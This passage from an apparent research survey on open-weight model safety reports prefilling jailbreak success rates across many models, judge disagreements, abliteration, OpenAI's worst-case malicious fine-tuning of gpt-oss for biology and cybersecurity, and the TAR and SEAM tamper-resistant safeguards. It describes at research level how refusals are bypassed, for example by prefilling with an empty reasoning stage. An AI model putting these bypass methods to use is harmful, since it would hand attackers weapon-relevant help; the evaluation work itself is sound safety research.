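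The comparison is still not perfectly matched, because the prefilled attempts vary while those without prefilling all repeat the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher baseline that makes small random changes to the request instead of repeating it exactly. This would probably raise the rates without prefilling somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps that Struppek and colleagues found.

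### Results with and without prefilling

The table gives the results for six large models. Qwen3-Next comes in two versions: Thinking has a reasoning stage and Instruct answers directly.

| Model | No prefill, 5 tries (best group) | No prefill, 115 tries | Best prefill type, 5 tries | Any prefill type, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
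| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |

With enough tries, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests without any prefill, so a chat-template evaluation that repeated its requests would have found the weakness. With Kimi-K2-Thinking, by contrast, a tester could send every request 115 times without a prefill, conclude that the model reliably refuses more than 90% of them, and miss that some prefill gets a harmful answer to every one.

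Kimi is one of nine chat models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests in 115 tries without a prefill. Prefilling raised their rates to between 70% and 100% when all the prefill types were available. A standard test is most misleading for these nine, which include several of the newest models in the study. The group leaves out OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose rate under prefilling ranged from 25% to 100% depending on how the testers handled its reasoning stage.

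Extra tries raised the success rate for some models much less than the formula suggests. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the best group of five tries succeeded on 14 requests, and all 115 tries together succeeded on 16. If every try at every request had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 8% in five tries would imply roughly 85% in 115, but the measured rate was 9%. Kimi evidently answers a small number of the requests fairly readily and refuses the rest almost every time. For DeepSeek-R1, the extra tries raised the number of successes from 96 to 149, which suggests that its refusals were much less consistent.

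More tries will expose the problem in a model like DeepSeek-R1, but they add almost nothing on a model like Kimi, where testers can find the problem only with a different kind of test.

Struppek and colleagues repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT, an older set of 313 requests covering a broader range of subjects, including disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. With any type of prefill, attack success rates again rose sharply, from 16% to 97% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, from 4% to 80% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and from 22% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

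Without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the ClearHarm requests and 22% of the StrongREJECT requests. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 67% and 29%. This was unexpected, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had found ClearHarm harder for attacks than StrongREJECT. The reason isn't clear, but the gap shows that a standard score depends heavily on the choice of requests. A publisher could get a much better figure for DeepSeek-R1 by testing it on StrongREJECT instead of ClearHarm.

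### Larger models were not safer

In a test of Meta's Llama 3 chat models without prefilling, the 1-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests with 115 tries, and the 405-billion-parameter version to 67%. In groups of five tries, the difference was larger, at 64% and 23%. Larger models are generally better at following instructions and recognising what a request is about, so one might expect them to resist better, and these results seem to confirm that.

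The advantage disappeared under prefilling. The any-type rate was 97% for both models, and the best-type rate was 87% for the small model and 91% for the large one. The larger model refused more often without prefilling, but its refusals were no harder to get past. In terms of the two probabilities used earlier, it had a lower $q$ and about the same $r$.

In one family, Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the any-type rate rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. This isn't good evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, because the differences between neighbouring sizes are close to the sampling error and the two larger models also have a different internal design from the smallest.

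The any-type rate shows little about the effect of model size, because most models score close to 100%. The best-type rate is lower, which makes differences easier to see. For the ordinary Qwen3 models, it falls from 82% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55% at 14 billion, then returns to 82% at 32 billion. The fall also depends on a disagreement between the two judges, because gpt-oss-safeguard alone gave the 14-billion-parameter model a higher rate than the smallest one.

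### A weak prefill can also overstate safety

The type of prefill made a very large difference. The figures below are means over six large recent models. These are the models in the earlier table, except Llama, plus gpt-oss-120b.

| What the attacker could use | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A generic affirmative opening | 20% |
| An affirmative opening adapted to each request | 47% |
| The type with the highest mean | 74% |
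| The best type for each model | about 79% |
| All 23 types | about 95% |

The generic opening was one of the three least effective of the 23 types, but it is the one testers are most likely to try because it is simple and well known. A tester who added only this opening could say the models had been tested against prefilling and publish a failure rate of 20%, even though the same models fail on nearly every request when an attacker tries everything in the study.

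Kwon's experiments on small models and the tests of the INSEP defence, both described earlier, used affirmative openings, so their results may not hold for the more effective types of prefill.

Models also differed in which types of prefill worked on them. Some types worked well on one or two models and badly on the rest, so a test with a small fixed selection could wrongly rank one model as safer than another because it left out the type that works on the first.

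An attacker can do better than the best of the 23 types. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most successful type had a success rate of 32%, the lowest such figure in the table. Struppek and colleagues then made a prefill specifically for this model and got 55%, and a second version reached 84%. They say that their model-specific prefills took little effort and that they did not optimise them heavily. A low success rate is therefore strong evidence only about the types tested, and it is much more convincing if the testers also spent some time looking for the particular model's weak points.

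### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

For models with a reasoning stage, the main tests put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. The model often wrote out harmful material in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues count such a reply as a successful attack.

Harmful content that appears only in a model's reasoning arguably should not count, because many chatbots hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so the user would see a refusal. Reasoning can also be tentative, and a model may mention dangerous facts there only to explain why it will not help. For a hosted chatbot, it is reasonable to score what the user sees.

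For an open-weight model, the case for counting it is better. Whoever runs the model can read everything it writes, and a refusal at the end doesn't take back the information that came before it. When Struppek and colleagues read some of the successful cases, they found that the harmful text was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code, and not the loose notes that one might expect from a reasoning stage. (They also note that such text often appeared before the model showed any sign of refusing.)

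The two judges, however, treat these replies differently. The instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard are to count any usable harmful content, whatever warnings or refusals follow. Qwen3Guard applies its own criteria and sometimes seems to give the final refusal more weight. In one example in the study, gpt-oss-safeguard gave such a reply 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness, while Qwen3Guard rated it harmless. Since both judges have to agree, that reply does not count as a success. In another example with the same structure, both rated the reply harmful.

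Struppek and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the prefill in the reasoning stage and again with it in the final answer. The results suggest how much the placement matters. Each figure is for the prefill type that scored highest under the judge or judges named.

| Position of the prefill | gpt-oss-safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stage | 91% | 98% | 55% |
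| Final answer | 91% | 100% | 89% |

Each judge alone gave a rate above 90%, whether the prefill was in the final answer or in the reasoning stage. The judges mostly agreed about which replies were harmful when the prefill was in the final answer, but much less when it was in the reasoning stage. Requiring both judges to rate a reply as harmful therefore lowers the scores of reasoning models in particular.

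This accounts for much of Qwen3-Next Thinking's good result. Its best-type rate was 88% according to gpt-oss-safeguard and 97% according to Qwen3Guard, but only 32% when both had to agree on the same answer. The second model-specific prefill reached 84% and led to harmful text in the final answer, where this dispute doesn't arise. The model probably does resist better than most, but 32% is likely too low for anyone who counts harmful reasoning.

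Independent evidence suggests that reasoning is harder for judges to classify than final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that classify unsafe text, including versions of both judges used here. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.4% on final answers and 79.6% on reasoning, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 83.6% and 75.7%. The reference labels came mostly from a vote among three other AI models, so these scores measure agreement with those models, not with human experts.

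The simplest remedy is to report the two cases separately. Readers could then see how often a model wrote harmful text only in its reasoning and decide, based on how people will use the model, whether to count it.

### Prefilled and abliterated models

Someone who has the weights can also remove refusals by abliteration, so Struppek and colleagues compared it with prefilling. They sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of three models.

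| Model | Abliterated, 5 tries | Best prefill type, 5 tries | Any prefill type, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 92% | 87% | 97% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that the abliterated models roughly match prefilling when the attacker can use every type of prefill, and this also holds for the third model, gpt-oss-120b. But that comparison gives prefilling 115 tries and abliteration five. With five tries each, which is a fairer comparison, abliteration was slightly ahead on the Instruct version and far ahead on the Thinking version.

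The researchers also compared answer quality. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from the prefilled model and from its abliterated version, giving priority to longer answers, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 which was more detailed. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. GPT-5.2 chose the abliterated model's answer in 86% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but for gpt-oss-120b it chose the prefilled answer in 87%. With the model-specific prefill, it chose the prefilled answer for Qwen3-Next Thinking in 28.5% of cases.

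This part of the study is preliminary. GPT-5.2 was instructed to reward detail, but a longer, more detailed answer can still be wrong. Abliteration may also damage a model's general ability, which a comparison of detail would not reveal. The way answers were selected probably favored prefilling, since its best answer came from a much larger pool.

Prefilling thus seems to be the easier method, but often not the most productive one. Once someone has made abliterated versions of the Qwen3-Next models, a user would get more detailed answers from them, in fewer tries, than by prefilling the originals. A prefilling test, even one that includes all 23 types, is therefore a poor guide to the worst that an attacker with the weights could do.

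### What a "harmful" answer amounts to

Every rate in the study depends on the judges. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of their errors. If the true success rate for a single try is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

The judge's errors can differ between models. In one of their worked examples, two models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is correct on 80% of each model's answers. It reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of error on the two.

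Over many tries, wrongly flagged answers add up just as real successes do. If a judge independently mistook 0.3% of refusals for harmful answers, it would flag at least one answer in 115 tries for about 29% of requests, even if the model always refused. The choice of judge can matter far more. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama-2 7B 100 times each. A search for refusal phrases found at least one harmful answer for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of them, a judge model for 50% and an informal reading by hand for about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that lacked the usual refusal phrases.

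The two judges in the prefilling study disagreed just as sharply about some models. Without prefilling, Qwen3Guard flagged a harmful answer from Qwen3-Next Instruct for 70% of the requests, gpt-oss-safeguard for 11%, and the two together for 7%. Qwen3Guard's figure was 70% both in the best group of five tries and across all 115, so these were probably not random errors. It seems to have consistently flagged some kind of reply that gpt-oss-safeguard did not. How safe this model appears in normal use therefore depends heavily on which judge is used.

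Requiring both judges to agree makes the headline figures more trustworthy, and the test without prefilling helps check them. In that test, Qwen3-Next Thinking answered each of the 179 requests 115 times, and the same two judges flagged at least one reply for only one request. Mistaking plain refusals for violations therefore can't explain a rate of 75% with prefilling. The test doesn't show how often the judges wrongly flag prefilled answers that sound cooperative but contain very little. The instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard count an explicit agreement to help as a violation even when the information is vague, although they give such replies the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Struppek and colleagues read some answers themselves and found a few errors in both directions, which did not seem to affect the overall trends.

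They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required weapons experts. They assume that most were largely right because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That assumption may be partly wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers that models had made deliberately wrong while appearing to comply. Five common judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful attacks. A new method, which checks the order of the steps in an answer and compares each step with web sources, still accepted 42%. On three of four earlier benchmarks, the new method rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers that had been counted as successes.

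Attacks can also make a model less accurate. Because dangerous answers are hard to check, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. All the attacks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Prefilling may harm answers less than that. Struppek and colleagues gave the Qwen3-Next models ordinary mathematics problems with the same types of prefill and found that most types caused little or no loss of accuracy. The main exceptions were types that garble the text, most of which were also poor attacks. But gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points when the prefill bypassed the reasoning stage. The models would have answered all these problems willingly, so the results don't show whether answers are equally accurate when a model would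 otherwise have refused.

Accuracy matters most when comparing models of different sizes. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an any-type rate of 92%, higher than Qwen3-Next Thinking's. Few people would consider it the more dangerous of the two, because such a small model knows little and makes many mistakes. The attack success rate measures whether refusals hold, so a model with a high rate may still give answers that are useless to an attacker.

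An any-type success is also less useful to an attacker than it may seem, because it means only that at least one of 115 answers was harmful. Someone without expertise would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. An expert could do so more easily but would usually need the help less.

Finally, most of the requests asked for general information and took little reasoning to answer. Struppek and colleagues did not test specialised technical problems, such as planning a difficult chemical conversion under particular conditions, where a model's help might make the greatest difference to a capable attacker. They expect prefilling to work on such problems too, but acknowledge that the success rate and the quality of the answers could differ.

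## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release judged by worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that the model's refusals would fail and measured how dangerous a skilled attacker could then make it. This gives an estimate of how much the model could help someone cause serious harm, which an attack success rate does not provide.

The release consists of two reasoning models, one with about 117 billion parameters and the other with about 21 billion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did its worst-case testing on the larger model because it is more capable.

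The larger model avoided unsafe output on OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, and in 98% to 99% of cases when testers added known jailbreaks. On a harder set of longer conversations, the range was 69% to 97%. But OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

### Building the most dangerous version

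*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity.

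OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It used its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help beyond what they could get elsewhere, enabling them to create known biological threats. The researchers left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because gpt-oss was far from High there and they did not expect a little extra training to change this.

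For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some that OpenAI had developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Early experiments showed that the model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they added training data for that skill. They compared the fine-tuned model with human experts, three other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

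### Biology: close to o3

The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
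| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

In the first test, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the experts. A tester who ran only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of ability.

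Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did one point better than o3 on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. In the model card, o3 is ahead on all four. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card's results are for the released version, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI also compared it with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released during the work. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, but would not advance them much.

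That conclusion is probably fair, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. But it also depended on timing, because the release of two strong competitors made gpt-oss look less important than it would have a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI had cut several biology-related training datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but this precaution had no visible effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

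### Cybersecurity: little gain from extra training

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the score on that test by less than the margin of error, and the model card reports a result 3 points below o3's.

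They also used five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. (OpenAI's two documents disagree about what happened with hints: the study reports some successes and the card reports none.)

Malicious fine-tuning was less useful for cybersecurity than for biology. The original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped, since the model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

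Several other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again, using the formula

$$\text{success within } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. When $\alpha = 1$, this is the formula for independent attempts used earlier. The fitted curve suggested that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might manage that many when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but on a live system, so many failures would probably attract attention.

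### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also sought comments on the method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models.

METR (2025) describes a narrow review. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

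The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and created a new test from protocols that are not online. It declined to have the model choose the best of several answers in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight.

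METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it makes an overall judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

This is a serious gap because the margin in biology seems to have been small. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and says it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests (the exception was ProtocolQA). If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, it was also fairly close to a threshold that outsiders cannot check. The margin was larger in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High.

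### What prefilling did to gpt-oss

Struppek and colleagues published their prefilling results about six months after the release. The results for gpt-oss varied greatly depending on how the reasoning stage was handled. The table gives results for the larger model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gpt-oss scored 96.2% on it without a prefill.

| Prefill | Attack success rate | Points lost on MATH-500 |
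|---|---|---|
| Any of the 23 types, in the reasoning stage | 25% | Not measured |
| Any of the 23 types, with the reasoning stage left empty | At least 99% | 10–54 for almost all types |
| One type made specifically for gpt-oss | 92% | 4.8 |

When the prefill was in the reasoning stage, the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. It may have resisted because OpenAI had trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Leaving the reasoning stage empty gives the model no chance to reason this way. Attacks on the smaller gpt-oss model also succeeded at least 99% of the time in this setting.

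A tester who prefilled only the reasoning stage would have wrongly concluded that gpt-oss was by far the safest large model in the study.

The second setting makes the model less capable. The three types of prefill that worked best across the large models lowered gpt-oss's MATH-500 score by between 17 and 38 points. The average loss on GPQA was 14.8 points.

Struppek and colleagues argue that this may matter little for many harmful requests, because answering them takes factual knowledge but little reasoning. The model card has some evidence for this. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss without tools, accuracy fell between the highest and lowest levels of reasoning effort by 39.5 points on a mathematics competition and 13 points on GPQA, but by only about 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Low effort still allows some reasoning, so an empty reasoning stage could lower accuracy further, but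 the loss seems to be much smaller for knowledge than for mathematics.

The loss would matter more to an attacker with a difficult technical problem, such as working out why an experiment failed. Even then it isn't dependable protection, because the prefill made for gpt-oss avoids most of it. That prefill lowered the GPQA score by only 4.1 points, and its harmful answers were longer, averaging 2,912 tokens against 1,754 for the general types.

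### Whether failed refusals should change the decision

A success rate of at least 99% looks like a serious failure, but it would not necessarily have changed OpenAI's decision. Suppose that $D(a)$ is the harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss by method $a$, such as prefilling, abliteration or malicious fine-tuning, and that $T$ is the most harm the publisher will accept. If

$$\max_a D(a) \le T$$

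then the harm from prefilling is also at most $T$, however often it succeeds. A publisher who has shown this does not need to know the attack success rate, and does not need to predict which new ways past the refusals people will discover.

The argument applies well to prefilling gpt-oss. OpenAI had already tested a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Prefilling with an empty reasoning stage also gets past nearly all refusals, but it makes the model worse at reasoning. Even the prefill made for gpt-oss lowers its scores by a few points. Someone who uses prefilling is therefore unlikely to get more dangerous help than OpenAI's researchers got from their fine-tuned models.

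Judging a release by worst-case fine-tuning also gives a developer less reason to raise refusal scores, since better refusals do not improve the result. But the safety argument requires a good estimate of the maximum harmful capability that fine-tuning can produce, and a threshold that covers all the harms that matter.

OpenAI's threshold covers only severe harm. A model needs no special skill to write threats, hateful propaganda or scam messages, so low scores in biology and hacking would not rule out these uses. Refusals are the main protection in the weights against these lesser harms, and OpenAI reported refusal scores only for the released model in the normal format. Wallace and colleagues note that many open-weight models already have uncensored versions, which people could use to produce such text, but they did not measure how much gpt-oss would add. The worst-case test therefore doesn't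 settle how much refusals should count in judging the risk of everyday misuse.

Weak elicitation (failing to get the best performance out of the model) is a bigger problem for the argument itself, because the model's true maximum may be higher than the best result testers achieve. OpenAI made a serious attempt, and the small gains from its additional methods suggest that no easy improvements of the kind it tried were left. Still, the researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and restoring the biology data they had filtered out might have helped. In biology, where the model was already close to o3, even a modest underestimate could matter.

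OpenAI's threat model also leaves out some plausible cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could download them and benefit from far more training than they could afford. OpenAI did not include this case, although letting others build on a model is one of the main reasons to publish its weights.

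Tools can also improve after release. This matters most in cybersecurity, where many of the failures came from poor use of tools and time. Better software around the model might fix some of them without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which software improved models' performance by helping them keep track of a task and pass parts of it to other agents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers understand such hidden potential poorly in open-weight models. It also reports more than 3 million downloads of the larger gpt-oss model a month, so OpenAI could not take the model back if its estimate turned out to be too low. A publisher can allow for this only by requiring a wide margin below the threshold at release.

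The conclusion also applies only to the model OpenAI tested. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated every model they evaluated clearly below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High when it released gpt-oss.

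If a future open-weight model crosses the threshold, the argument no longer supports publishing it. The publisher would have to keep the weights private or show that the safeguards still work when an attacker has the weights. Refusals like those of gpt-oss could not meet that standard, because prefilling gets past nearly all of them without any training. Attack success rates therefore matter most for models that could do severe harm.

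Comparing each release only with the models already available has a similar problem. If every new model is two points better than the last, each can look like a negligible addition, but ten releases add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk too. OpenAI did so by applying the High threshold, but outsiders can't judge how well the threshold limits the total gain while the criteria remain private.

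### Whether anyone has repeated the method

Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. Their paper is dated August 2026, but a version appeared in 2025, so the statement may not cover the latest releases from OpenAI or its competitors. A developer could also have run such tests without publishing them.

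At least one other developer, Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, now endorses worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They call such testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, architecture or tools, which would help with the problem of successor models.

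The framework describes Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Selected security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, this staged release does not show that anyone trained GLM-5.3 to be as dangerous as possible.

Outside researchers can do similar work after a model is released. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests on Evo 2, an open-weight biology model whose developers had left some dangerous material out of its training data. The results suggest that an attacker may be able to recover some of the missing capabilities by fine-tuning. That finding could influence the next release, but Evo 2's weights were already public.

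The method has not spread further, perhaps partly because of the resources it requires. OpenAI used its own training software, specialist data and a stronger closed model for comparison, which smaller developers may not have. There is also no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues point out that results can depend heavily on the training data and settings testers choose, so a developer could run a weak version of the test and report a reassuring result.

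## TAR and SEAM: tamper-resistant safeguards tested without fine-tuning

OpenAI assumed that a skilled attacker could train the refusals out of gpt-oss. Other researchers have tried to make this harder with tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive further training. Two prominent examples are TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and SEAM, which makes a model lose its general abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. Their developers tested both against fine-tuning. In 2026, other researchers tried abliteration and prefilling instead, and abliteration did far more damage than prefilling.

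### How TAR rehearses an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step of TAR's training, they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original so that the same attack would have done less harm. In symbols, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

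$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{ret}}\,L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is an attack drawn from a training set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after that attack. The first term is the average harm after an attack. The second rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance between the two terms.

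Each rehearsed attack lasts 64 steps, and tracing how every original weight affects the outcome would take too much computing. As an approximation, the researchers work out which change would make the attacked copy safer and apply the same change to the original.

TAR has two versions, and the evidence for them differs a lot. The first is meant to keep expert knowledge about weapons out of a model's answers. Its $L_{\text{TR}}$ rewards the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about text on the subject. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge where guessing scores 25%. The last column averages results over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

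| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The best alternative method scored 61.3% on biosecurity after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

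The second version protects refusals, so it is the relevant one for prefilling. Here $L_{\text{TR}}$ falls as the attacked copy comes to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was slightly lower with TAR (63.9%) than for the ordinary Llama model (72.5%). However, TAR noticeably reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

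Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that they considered only attackers who fine-tune, and that TAR's training does not target jailbreaks. They also found that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which takes less compute and trains a small number of added weights.

### How SEAM makes an attack backfire

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) instead accept that an attacker can train the model on harmful data, and try to make that training ruin the model.

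Fine-tuning moves the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the error on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient of the error on harmless data. An attacker's step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the error on harmless data becomes

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

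If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $g_a\cdot g_b$ is negative and the error on harmless data rises. The attacker then makes the model worse at everything else while teaching it to comply. SEAM trains a model to have this property by minimising

$$L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha L_{\text{up}}+\beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The first term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The middle term, $L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the model stable. Without this term, general ability fell to about the level of guessing. The last term pushes the gradients apart.

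The main tests of SEAM used Llama-2 7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks left the model safe. After the strongest attack in the main comparison, its general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest harmless, a classifier's average harmfulness score was 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for the SEAM model. The SEAM model also kept its general ability in that case, so the safeguard held without destroying it.

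Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main set achieved this. But in a separate test on harmful subjects that SEAM had not seen in training, the mildest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which meets their definition. The harmfulness score is only just over the threshold and well below the undefended model's 27.1%, but it slightly weakens their claim. They also acknowledge that attackers might find ways to train for one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, and that they have not tested SEAM on very large models.

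### Small changes to a fine-tuning attack

The first serious challenge to such claims used only fine-tuning and a change of prompt format. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the knowledge version of TAR and an older defence called RepNoise. They left out TAR's refusal version because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

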